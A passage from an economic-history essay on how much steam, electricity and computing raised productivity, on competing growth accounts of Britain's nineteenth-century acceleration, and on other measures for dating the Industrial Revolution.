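These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other activities without anybody paying for them. Crafts argues that spillovers were negligible before 1850. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres, and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers were probably larger later in the century, when better engines supplied smoother power to bigger factories and steamships made trade cheaper. Including them would therefore raise steam's estimated contribution but would not make it peak any earlier.

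The economic historian Robert Fogel raised an objection that works in the opposite direction. He held that a technology deserves credit only for the second term, because investors who had not bought steam engines would have earned a normal return on something else. By that standard, steam added 0.04 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1850 and 0.21 between 1850 and 1870. Steam's true contribution probably lies between the two estimates, since so much money could hardly have gone into other projects without lowering their returns.

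### Why steam was slow to spread

In 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (1910) |

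The costs of steam power are nominal and refer to a Lancashire textile mill, except for the first, which is for an engine at a mine. They stayed the same between 1800 and 1830 while other prices fell, so steam power became more expensive in real terms. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital in 1830. Mill owners kept building water wheels, and water power more than doubled between 1760 and 1830.

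Early steam engines burned too much coal. According to Crafts, Newcomen's engine used about 30 lb per horsepower-hour and Watt's used 12.5 lb. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 lb by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb by the early twentieth. Arthur Woolf had built high-pressure engines in Cornwall early in the nineteenth century because the tin mines there paid high prices for coal. But high pressure requires a strong boiler, and textile mills had no economical one until the early 1840s. The theory of heat did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until after 1850, and engineers then put much more effort into it.

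Fuel consumption held back steamships even more, because they had to carry their coal. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but marine engines at the time used about 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, and the coal filled space that could have held cargo. As late as 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable.

The market for stationary engines was also narrow. Mines and cotton mills had almost half of all steam power even in 1870, while farms and most services hardly used it.

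The figures for 1800–1830 are the least reliable, because nobody counted engines systematically between the expiry of Watt's patent in 1800 and the first factory returns in 1838. Crafts assumed that only Cornish engines improved in those years. If all engines had improved as fast as they did between 1830 and 1850, steam's contribution to annual growth would be less than 0.02 percentage points higher, because there were so few engines.

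### Electricity and computing

In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) made a similar calculation for electricity in the United States. Crafts's later papers compare estimates for steam with those of the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for computing and telecommunications.

| Technology | Place and period | Contribution to growth in labour productivity, points a year |
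|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Electricity, without spillovers | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.30 |
| Electricity, with spillovers | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
| Computing | United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing | United States, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computing | United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Crafts compared electricity's 0.54 points with an early estimate of 0.24 for steam between 1830 and 1860 and concluded that electricity had done far more. The comparison is uneven because the electricity figure includes 0.24 points of spillovers and the steam figure includes none. Without spillovers, electricity added less per year than steam did at its peak, although it raised growth sooner after its invention.

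Computing's lead over steam before 1990 is also smaller than it looks. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, and Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 points to the computing figures. Those figures leave out farming and government, so they are somewhat higher than they would be for the whole economy. By the late 1990s, though, computing was well ahead however it is measured.

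Crafts puts the lag at about eighty years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and forty for electricity. Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories. A single steam engine had driven all the machines through shafts and belts. With electric motors, each machine could have its own power and stand wherever the work required. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, sees this kind of reorganisation as a general cause of delay. Steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines, and computing changed office work.

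Computing improved productivity quickly compared with steam, though it became known for its supposed lack of results when the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Crafts adds that the same remark would not have been true of steam in 1800, because steam was not yet everywhere.

The length of each lag depends on when you start counting. Counted from Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam took almost 140 years instead of eighty. Computing took at least twenty years from the first commercial machines of the early 1950s, but hardly any time from the microprocessor of 1971. The lags seem to have shortened, which Crafts, quoted in the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), plausibly attributes to better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets.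 But three technologies are too few to predict the next lag with any precision.

### How widely technology improved

Historians have argued for decades about whether most industries were improving in the late eighteenth century. If most were, the improving industries' small starting share of the economy cannot be the main reason national growth was slow. Crafts and Harley concluded that innovation was concentrated in a few industries, especially cotton and iron, while most of the economy changed little. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the national estimates used unreliable weights, neglected work outside factories and relied on data for adult men, and so made a varied economy look uniformly slow-growing.

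Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, describes two later attempts to determine how widely productivity growth had spread across industries. In 1997 Peter Temin pointed out that Britain exported paper, soap and woollen goods as well as cotton and iron. If only cotton and iron had become more productive, one would expect Britain to specialise in them and import its other manufactures. Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 with a simulated economy in which the older industries exported more without any TFP growth. In their model, Britain's growing population needed imported food, exports had to pay for it, and foreign goods were poor substitutes for British ones. The simulation shows that Temin's evidence is compatible with productivity growth in only a few industries, but doesn't establish that growth was that narrow.

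Pereira looked for breaks in the output of individual industries. The test he used tries every possible year, compares a steady trend with one that shifts in that year, and keeps the year in which the shift improves the fit most. Trying many years makes a lucky result more likely, so the test sets a higher threshold than usual. Pereira reasoned that if progress was narrow, only cotton and iron should show breaks before 1800. In fact thirteen of the fifteen industries for which he gives results had one, and growth rose in eleven of them. Some examples:

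| Industry | Break | Growth before, % a year | Growth after, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tin | 1783 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Building | 1792 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugar | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

This is good evidence that growth picked up in many trades. Most of the data come from Hoffmann, but his mistake was in the weights, which do not affect a single industry's series. However, the test does not measure productivity. Population growth more than doubled in the second half of the century, and a larger population buys more cloth and paper even if they are made no more efficiently.

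The accelerations also varied widely in size. If linen made up a hypothetical 5% of industry, its faster growth would have added only 0.06 percentage points to industrial growth. Several of the breaks come so close to the end of the period that the growth rate after them means little. The sugar series, for example, covers only three years after its break.

The results for 1800–1850 show that such rates can depend heavily on the data series used. In one of the two pig iron series Pereira tested, growth rises from 4.8% to 7.4% a year after 1844, while in the other it falls from 5% to 3.3% after 1847. Growth rose in 16 of the 29 industrial series, but of the 18 breaks in 1830 or later, 11 were slowdowns. Pereira's data therefore do not show a general acceleration in industrial output that could explain the faster national growth from around 1830.

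Patents are better evidence that innovation was widespread. Cotton and iron accounted for only 11% of them, so people in many other trades were at least trying to invent things. Pereira acknowledges that patenting may have risen partly because capitalism spread and more inventors sought legal protection for their ideas.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because many trades could have been improving while a few accounted for most of the gain. Crafts used Harley's figures to split growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860 into the contributions of the "modernised" sectors (cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways) and the rest of the economy. The modernised sectors contributed 0.46 percentage points of the total growth of 0.78% a year, including 0.34 of the 0.56 points of TFP growth. The other 0.22 points of TFP growth came from farming and everything else. That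 contribution is too large to ignore, but it implies very slow progress because these sectors made up most of the economy.

### A new method of invention

*Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) concludes that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'" rather than fast productivity growth in the short run. In Crafts's account, the new method raised technological progress in the long run.

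A single technology raises the level of output once, while a better method of invention raises the growth rate for as long as the method keeps working. A machine that raises national output by 20% over forty years adds a little under half a percentage point to annual growth while it spreads. A method of invention that raises TFP growth from 0.2% to 0.7% a year adds half a point, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart in the growth figures for the first forty years.

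Crafts's 2020 paper describes the new method as using early scientific techniques to find out what worked, then sharing the knowledge with people who could improve on it. This follows Mokyr, who has stressed that innovation did not run into diminishing returns and die out, as it had in earlier periods. Patents give some support. Of those granted between 1702 and 1841, half of the most important 0.5% had appeared by 1794, but half of the total came after 1823. The great breakthroughs came first, followed by many more small improvements. Some of the later increase may just show that inventors had become more used to patenting.

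The growth figures after 1830 fit this account. In Crafts's 2019 estimates, TFP grew by 0.46% a year from 1830 to 1856, by 1.34% from 1856 to 1873, and by 0.68% from 1873 to 1913. Cotton machinery was long established by that last period, yet TFP still grew more than three times as fast as the 0.19% a year of 1800–1830.

Crafts thinks AI may be the basis of a fourth industrial revolution, because it could both serve as a general-purpose technology and make research more productive. He expects AI to take time to affect productivity, but less time than steam or electricity did, partly because machine-learning systems can improve themselves. Kishtainy reaches much the same view, and neither gives a date or growth rate.

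As a general-purpose technology, AI would raise output as firms adopted it. The part of its effect that came from its use as a method of invention would follow after a second lag, while firms turned its discoveries into products and put them into use. The British case shows that this can take a long time, though the shorter lag for computing suggests that it need not take eighty years.

### The cost of access to knowledge

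If growth depended on a better method of invention, countries where people could learn that method more easily should have grown faster. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026) tested this in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* by comparing Britain with France, using about 12,500 British patents from 1700 to 1849 and 11,000 French patents from 1791 to 1844.

In Rosenberger and colleagues' model, people choose between ordinary work and research. Researchers must first spend part of their time learning what others already know, and how much depends on the country and the technology. Apprenticeships, technical books and scientific societies all reduce that time. Advances in one technology also help with others. Rosenberger and colleagues measured these links by tracing inventors who patented first in one field and later in another, since patents of the time did not cite each other.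 They then worked out how much learning time would produce the pattern of invention in each country.

France had more possible inventors because its population was larger, but Britain's costs were lower on average, by enough to outweigh this advantage. This qualifies Kremer's theory that more people means more ideas.

If neither country had used the other's inventions, an economy with British costs would have grown about one percentage point a year faster than one with French costs for the first two decades. But both did, which reduced the advantage to about half a point in the early decades and to a tenth of a point soon afterwards. British industry actually grew between 0.6 and 1.2 points a year faster than French industry from 1815 to the 1860s, so access to knowledge appears to account for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the difference.

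The timing does not match very well, though. If the transition began in the 1770s, which Rosenberger and colleagues give as the usual starting date, most of the simulated advantage would have disappeared by 1815, when the measured comparison starts. The gap in output per head was also much smaller than the gap in industry. Output per head grew 0.47% a year in England and 0.30% in France between 1780 and 1850.

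Rosenberger and colleagues checked their cost estimates against the number of books on each technology in English and French. Britain had relatively more books in the fields where its estimated costs were lower. This supports the estimates, but books may be a result of invention as well as a cause, since a field with many inventors has more to write about and more people to buy the books. The study makes a good case that access to knowledge affected where invention happened. It does not explain why invention took so long to raise British growth, because it compares countries rather than decades.

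### What a lag does to the counting rule

Because growth lags invention, counting technological revolutions by changes in growth dates a technology to when it spread, not when it was invented. Steam spread in the 1850s and 1860s, and the timing depended on boilers and the price of coal as much as on Watt's engine.

A flat growth rate is also weak evidence that no revolution is under way. Suppose someone gives a new technology a 50% chance of transforming the economy and expects it to fail otherwise. If 90% of transformative technologies leave growth unchanged for their first thirty years, and all failures do, then thirty years of flat growth should lower that estimate only to 47%. These numbers are invented, but steam's contribution of 0.02 percentage points a year in 1830 suggests that they are not far-fetched.

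Most failed technologies also have no visible effect on growth, so flat growth is not evidence that a revolution is coming. The claim that one is coming can be tested only if its defenders say how long the effect on growth should take. If only one transformative technology in ten still had no visible effect after eighty years, eighty flat years would lower a 50% chance that a technology is transformative to 9%. Flat growth is stronger evidence against a technology when lags are shorter, so thirty years without an acceleration should count for more today than it would have against steam in 1800.

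## What caused the British acceleration: technology, land, capital and population

Under the counting rule, an acceleration is a sign of new technology, but output per head can also grow faster because people invest more, they spend longer at school, or the economy comes to depend less on scarce land. Growth accounts can separate some of these causes. Britain's annual growth in output per head rose by almost 0.8 percentage points around the 1830s, but in the most detailed accounts hardly any of the rise came from total factor productivity.

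### Growth accounts before and after the 1830s

*Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870* (Broadberry and de Pleijt, 2021) gives the first estimates of Britain's capital stock before 1760. It adds up investment decade by decade, mostly assuming that buildings lasted 80 to 100 years and machinery 20 to 40. Broadberry then combined the capital figures with estimates of schooling, farmland and days worked. The table shows how much each contributed to growth in output per head, in percentage points a year.

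| | 1690s–1830s | 1830s–1860s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days worked | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Schooling | 0.02 | 0.30 | +0.28 |
| Capital per head | 0.04 | 0.51 | +0.47 |
| Land per head | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| TFP | 0.31 | 0.36 | +0.05 |
| **Output per head** | **0.34** | **1.11** | **+0.77** |

The original figures for capital and land in the later period, 0.34 and −0.23, were almost certainly calculated with the weights for the earlier period. They make the inputs add up to 0.47, not Broadberry's total of 0.75. The weights Broadberry states for the later period give 0.51 and −0.12, which bring the total to 0.75.

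Capital accounts for about three-fifths of the acceleration, schooling for more than a third, and total factor productivity (TFP) for about 6%. If TFP growth measured technical progress, technical progress barely sped up in the 1830s.

Much of this result depends on the change in weights. In the 1830s, the weight on capital rises from 20% to 30% and the weight on land falls from 20% to 10%. After that, capital per head grew by about 1.7% a year, while land per head shrank by about 1.2%. Moving a tenth of the total weight from land to capital therefore adds 0.1 × (1.7 + 1.2), or nearly 0.3 percentage points a year, to the growth attributed to inputs, and subtracts the same amount from TFP growth. With unchanged weights, TFP growth after the 1830s would have been 0.64% a year, double the earlier rate.

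The weights should match each input's share of national income. Crafts estimates that capital's share rose from 24% in 1830 to 31% in 1860, while land's fell from 15% to 9%. Broadberry's later weights therefore fit the end of the period better than the start. Weights of 25% for capital and 15% for land would give TFP growth of about 0.5% a year.

The contribution from schooling is doubtful too. Broadberry treats a 10% rise in average years of schooling as a 10% rise in human capital, with a weight of 20%. In his accounts for the years after 1870, he instead assumes that each extra year at school makes a worker 6% more productive. Suppose that average schooling rose from 2 years to 3.1 between the 1830s and the 1860s. These levels are invented, but they match the growth rate his figures imply. Under the later method, each worker would become 6.6% more productive. With labour at 60% of income,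 schooling would add about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.30, and the difference would be counted as TFP growth.

Crafts leaves schooling and days worked out of his accounts, and finds TFP growth of 0.38% a year for 1800–1830 and 0.64% for 1830–1860. After 1830 he gives capital and land the same weights as Broadberry does, so nearly all of the gap between his 0.64% and Broadberry's 0.36% comes from schooling and days worked.

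The capital figures have a more basic weakness. Broadberry and de Pleijt had few direct records of investment in factories, so they assumed it was proportional to the increase in industrial output. They estimated investment in shops and warehouses the same way. If output grows faster for any reason, estimated investment in these sectors rises too. The accounts are therefore poor evidence that investment caused the acceleration, though the figures for railways come from separate records.

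Investment seems to have risen at about the right time to help explain the acceleration. In Broadberry and de Pleijt's estimates, domestic investment rose from 4.9% of GDP in the 1820s to 10.5% in the 1840s. Rostow had argued that a "take-off" required a rise from about 5% to 10% within two decades, but he dated Britain's to the years after 1783. Broadberry and de Pleijt describe the long-run rise as much more gradual than he suggested, although their figures show a rise of the size he described about fifty years after his date.

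### Investment that followed from technology

Growth accounts credit capital even with investment that new technology made worthwhile, such as the railways. One way to correct for this is to credit technology with all the investment needed to keep capital growing as fast as output. With labour and capital as the only inputs, and α as capital's weight, the growth-accounting equation becomes

Δy/y = (ΔA/A) / (1 − α) + [α / (1 − α)] × growth of K/Y.

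Here y is output per head, A is TFP, and K/Y is the ratio of capital to output. If the ratio stays constant, the last term is zero and the equation attributes all growth in output per head to technology. A constant ratio is a reasonable benchmark for Britain, because Broadberry and de Pleijt find no clear trend in it from the fifteenth century onwards when houses are excluded from capital.

Their own accounts include only these two inputs, with a weight of 0.4 on capital. TFP growth rises from 0.26% a year before the 1830s to 0.43% afterwards. Dividing both rates by 0.6 gives 0.43% and 0.72%, a rise of 0.29 percentage points, or almost two-fifths of the acceleration. The rest came from capital, which grew slightly more slowly than output in the first period and faster than output in the second.

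Technology's true share could be larger, since the railways absorbed much of the extra capital. It could also be smaller if Fogel's argument about steam holds, because investors would have put some of the money into other things. The accounts cannot resolve this because they measure how fast each input grew, but not how much people would have invested without the inventions.

### Measuring productivity from wages and population

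In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 without using GDP. They relied mainly on real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period. Their 2021 working paper describes the method in full.

In the simplest version, farms and workshops produce output from labour L and a fixed amount of land Z:

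Y = A Z^α L^(1−α).

Employers hire workers until the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Taking logarithms, this gives a labour-demand equation,

w = φ + a − αl,

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, a of productivity and l of the number of workers, and φ is a constant. If productivity stays the same, 1% more workers lower the wage by α%. Anyone who knows α can therefore work out productivity from wages and population.

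On a chart of wages against population, England moved up and down a single downward-sloping line from 1300 to 1630. When plagues cut the population, wages rose, and when the population recovered, wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not grown, because the same number of people would otherwise have earned more. Then, during the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which can only happen in this model if productivity is growing.

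Estimating α is difficult because population also responds to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues addressed this by using the Black Death, which killed people for reasons that had little to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, and skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. The comparison gives an α of 0.70, which means that losing one-third of the population raises wages by about one-third.

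The fuller model includes capital, with a weight of β. Employers invest more when there are more workers, so the slope becomes α/(1 − β). The estimates of 0.54 for α and 0.23 for β give the same slope of 0.70. The table shows estimated productivity growth in percent per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
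| With capital, land's weight fixed | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, land's weight falling after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Its 95% ranges for productivity growth are 1% to 4% per decade in the middle period and 3% to 8% after 1810. These overlap slightly, so growth may have risen by much less than the difference between the central figures.

In all three versions of the model, productivity growth is zero before 1600. Broadberry's accounts, which start from output instead of wages, give a similar result. In them, TFP rises a little after the Black Death, then falls until the 1640s. The 1600 date is uncertain. In the simplest version, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60%, rising to 73% for before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed a break in 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution, so their results are not independent evidence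 of when it sped up growth.

Productivity in this model is a residual, like TFP, so it covers much more than technology. Bouscasse and colleagues say it includes, among other things, institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. If employers gradually lost the power to hold wages below what workers produced, that would also appear in the model as productivity growth.

### The falling importance of land

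When Bouscasse and colleagues let land become less important, their estimate of productivity growth after 1810 drops from 16% to 5% per decade, or from 1.5% to 0.5% per year.

The difference is so large because the population was growing quickly. If land has a weight of 0.54, population growth of 1.34% a year reduces annual growth in output per head by 0.72 percentage points. Wages still rose after 1800, so productivity must have grown very fast to offset this drag. If land has a smaller weight, the drag is smaller, and less productivity growth is needed to explain the same rise in wages.

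Coal is the main reason to think that land did matter less. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of annual energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules.

| Source | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draught animals | 21 | 33 | 34 | 50 |
| People | 15 | 27 | 42 | 68 |
| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |

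In 1560 nearly all energy came from the land, which provided pasture for horses, food for people and forests for firewood. By 1850 coal supplied 92% of energy.

The model measures the change from land rents. If landowners and workers are each paid according to what they add to output, then

total rents / total wages = α / (1 − α − β).

After 1760 the numbers of workers and machines rose enormously while the amount of land stayed the same. If α, the weight of land, had stayed fixed, rents would have kept up with the total wage bill. Rents rose only modestly, so in the model α falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860, while the weight of capital rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and that of labour from 0.23 to 0.36. These weights imply that the ratio of rents to wages fell from 2.3 to 0.8.

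When land has a lower weight, growth in labour and capital raises output more. Doubling both on the same land raises output by 64% with the new weights, compared with 38% with the old ones. Most of this gain appears gradually as the population and the capital stock grow, so in the model it counts as their contribution rather than as productivity growth. Broadberry's change of weights works in the same way, but it reduces TFP growth by only 0.28 percentage points a year, compared with a full point here.

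The long-run effect on living standards could be large. In a version of the model that also allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% per decade eventually raises wages fourfold if α is 0.49, but nineteenfold if α is 0.22. Population growth eventually stops wages from rising further in both cases, but it holds them down much less when land is unimportant.

Bouscasse and colleagues call this structural change, but they also say that the choice between that label and productivity is "a matter of how detailed a model one considers". An economy that starts to run on coal has adopted a new technology in any ordinary sense. The 16% figure therefore includes much of what historians mean by the Industrial Revolution that the 5% figure leaves out.

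Steam explains only part of the acceleration, though Bouscasse and colleagues attribute most of it to steam. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800. Even if every engine had run for 4,000 hours a year and been as wasteful as Newcomen's, they would have burned about 1.9 million tonnes of coal, less than a seventh of the coal energy in the table. Most coal in 1800 must have gone to heating homes and to industries that needed heat, where it replaced wood.

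Trade mattered as well, because a country that imports grain needs less farmland of its own, even without new technology. Broadberry and de Pleijt find that land made up 51% of national wealth in 1750 and 52% in 1800, then fell to 37% by 1850 and 24% by 1870. They connect this fall with Britain's opening to large food imports.

The size of the effect is the weakest part of the argument. In a model of this kind, the weights should equal shares of national income, but Crafts puts land's share at 22% in 1770, not 54%, and labour's at 61%, not 23%. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that land's share would be lower than their estimate if labour is a poor substitute for land. Adjusting for this lowers it from 70% to 46% in the simplest version of their model, and would lower the fuller model's 54% to about 36%, still well above the measured share. Land's measured share also fell by more than half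 by 1860, so the decline itself is well supported. But if land's weight started closer to 20%, population growth was a smaller drag, and the removal of that drag explains less of the acceleration than the drop from 16% to 5% suggests.

### Why wages lagged behind

Wages provide another check on what drove growth, because they show who gained from it. In Robert Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 18%. In 2009 Allen named the early decades of the nineteenth century "Engels' pause", after Engels, who complained that industrialists grew rich on the misery of their workers.

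Allen's explanation centres on capital. The new industries needed a great deal of it, savings built up slowly, and labour was a poor substitute. Profits therefore rose as a share of income until the capital stock caught up with demand and wages began to rise. In his estimates, labour's share of national income fell from 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while capital's rose from 26% to 47%.

Bouscasse and colleagues emphasize population. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was growing, because more people were working the same land. By Crafts's figures, population growth rose from 0.36% a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. Earlier studies suggest that the old economy could support just under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages, and by 1820 there were 35% more people than that limit would have allowed. An earlier estimate by Crafts and Mills implies that each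 extra 1% of population lowered wages by about 0.7%, which matches the ratio estimated from the Black Death. On that basis, Crafts calculates that wages should have fallen by about 25%, or 19% with compounding, but they rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820.

However, the population argument does not really explain Allen's puzzle, which was why wages grew more slowly than output per worker. In the simple model, a larger workforce lowers both by the same percentage. This can explain why wages grew more slowly than productivity, but for them to grow more slowly than output per worker, labour's share of income has to fall. Allen himself thought that both forces were at work, and called population growth "a necessary condition for stationary real wages".

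Crafts found that most of the fall in labour's share disappears with a better price index. Labour's share is

(money wage / price of output) / output per worker.

The right price index here covers everything Britain produced. Allen had no such index for these years, so he used the cost of living. The two indices diverged because Britain's exports, especially cotton cloth, became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on other things. Crafts used the new price index from the Broadberry series.

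| 1770 = 100 | Output per worker | Wages, adjusted for the cost of living | Wages, adjusted for the price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker rose by 9.6%. Wages adjusted for the price of output rose by 19.3%, so labour's share rose from 55.8% to 60.7%. If wages are adjusted for the cost of living instead, they rose by only 4.6%, and labour's share would appear to fall to 53.3%.

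Other estimates support Crafts, as none shows labour's share falling to anywhere near 44%. Clark's figures show it rising from 58% in 1800 to 65% in 1860. Allen's own later work, which uses tables of the incomes of different social classes, puts it at 57% in both 1798 and 1846.

Capital's share of income rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost all of the gain came from landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 9%. This fits the declining importance of land. Crafts describes it as a shift from the old rich to the new rich.

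Workers still had reason to feel left behind. In 1830 their wages bought only 14% more than in 1770, while output per worker had grown by 25%. Some did far worse than average. Handloom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830, and after 1820 the power loom destroyed most of their jobs. But for workers as a whole, the main reason for slow wage growth was that productivity also grew slowly. Crafts makes this point with a second way of calculating TFP growth:

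ΔA/A = 0.6 × wage growth + 0.25 × growth in the profit rate + 0.15 × growth in rents.

An economy that gets little more output from its inputs can pay little more for them. Using weights for 1800–1830, this method gives TFP growth of 0.54% a year for those decades, which is somewhat above the 0.38% from his other accounts but still low.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and others have cited Engels' pause as a warning about AI, which they fear could raise output while holding down wages. Crafts concludes that Britain is a poor precedent because it had neither rapid productivity growth nor a large fall in labour's share of income.

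### Sizing the revolution by productivity

For measuring technological change, the counting rule ought to work better with productivity growth than with output per head, but the result then depends heavily on how the accounts treat land and capital. The table gives annual growth rates in percent.

| Measure | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head, Broadberry | 0.34 | 1.11 | 3.3 |
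| TFP, Broadberry | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| TFP, Broadberry's figures with unchanged weights | 0.31 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| TFP, Crafts | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues, land's weight falling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues, land's weight fixed | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 |

The periods differ, with breaks in the 1830s for Broadberry, 1830 for Crafts and 1810 for Bouscasse and colleagues. Even so, the same historical change appears as a small improvement in one row and a fivefold increase in another. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count coal, railways and schooling as technology, and better data on output would not resolve that question.

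Population growth cannot have caused the acceleration, because it held output per head back and was faster after the 1830s than before. It did make the acceleration smaller. With Broadberry's later weights, if Britain had had the same inventions but no population growth, output per head would have grown about 0.12 percentage points a year faster from land alone. As in a Malthusian economy, a large enough rise in population growth could completely offset faster technical progress, leaving no acceleration in output per head to count under the rule.

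## Other ways to measure a technological revolution

Besides economic growth, historians have identified technological revolutions by changes in the jobs people did, the conditions they lived in and the technologies they adopted. The measure they choose affects how many revolutions they count and when they date the British one.

| Measure | Number of revolutions | Date of the British one |
|---|---|---|
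| Growth in output per head | Two in Britain, 1270–1913 | 1820s or 1830s |
| Movement of workers into industry | One | Largely before 1700 |
| Human welfare and power | One in recorded history | 1800–1880, for the world |
| General-purpose technologies | Three or four | From the 1770s |
| Clusters of related technologies | Five | 1770s, with a second in the 1830s |

### Where people worked

As countries develop, workers leave farming for industry and services, so one could date an industrial revolution by industry's share of the labour force. Broadberry puts the British share at 22.7% in 1522, 34.0% in 1700, 36.4% in 1801 and 45.6% in 1851. About half of the rise came before 1700, when there were almost no factories, and only a tenth came in the eighteenth century. But the share rose fastest after 1801, by about 2 percentage points a decade, compared with about 0.6 before 1700.

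Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, finds no late rise in industrial work among men. The share of men who made physical products, including village blacksmiths and builders, rose from 30% in 1601 to 43% in 1701, then stayed almost flat until 1900. In France the share was only 16% in the early eighteenth century. Although the national share in England and Wales barely changed after 1701, a lot of industry moved between regions. Norfolk was the most industrial county in 1700, with 60% of its men in such work, but much of the south and east then lost industry as textiles moved to the northern coalfields.

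The best evidence for the seventeenth-century shift away from farming comes from wills. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2017), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, collected the occupations of nearly 415,000 men who left wills in England. These men were 53 on average, while the average worker was 39, so Wallis and his co-authors moved their series back by twenty years. They also added London, where hardly anybody farmed. They estimate that farming employed about 68% of men around 1600 and about 45% by the early eighteenth century.

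Rich men were more likely to leave a will, so the records include too many merchants and too few farmers. Wallis and colleagues estimated this bias by comparing times and places where many men left wills with those where few did. With the correction, farming's share falls only to 52%. Industry's share rises from 25% to 32% and services' share from 7% to 15%, so about half of the men who left farming did not go into industry. As a check, they collected the occupations of 231,552 fathers of London apprentices and found the same movement out of farming.

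Clark and two colleagues earlier used wills to argue that farming's share stayed near 60% through the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Wallis and his co-authors reply that the later of Clark's two samples, from the 1650s, describes the years around 1640, when the shift had barely begun. That sample also omits London, which grew from 2.6% of England's population in 1550 to 7.5% in 1650. The larger sample Wallis and his co-authors use makes it hard to defend the claim that farming's share was stable.

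The early date changes the explanation of later growth. If large numbers of workers had moved into industry during the classic Industrial Revolution, the added workers could account for much of the added output. Since many had already moved, Broadberry concludes that output per worker in industry must have risen quickly after 1759.

The share of the labour force working in industry is a poor guide to technological change because it can rise without new technology and fall as technology advances. In the seventeenth century, industry grew by employing more men with hand tools. Machines later allowed the same share of the workforce to produce far more. Textiles employed about 11% of men in 1701 and a smaller share in the nineteenth century, although cloth output had soared. Industry's share of British employment fell from 46.5% in 1950 to 18.4% in 2005, while computers were spreading.

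### Human welfare and power

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser 2017) compares the Industrial Revolution with other events since 1000 BC by charting six indicators.

| Indicator | Basis of the figures before about 1800 |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | An assumed slow rise between 25 and 30 years |
| GDP per head | De Long's world estimates |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | An assumed slow fall; estimates start in 1820 |
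| Energy captured per person | Estimates for the leading societies of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Scores for the same societies |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Set at zero; ratings start in 1800 |

The historian Ian Morris produced the energy and war-making figures. Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity to represent technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly people and goods.

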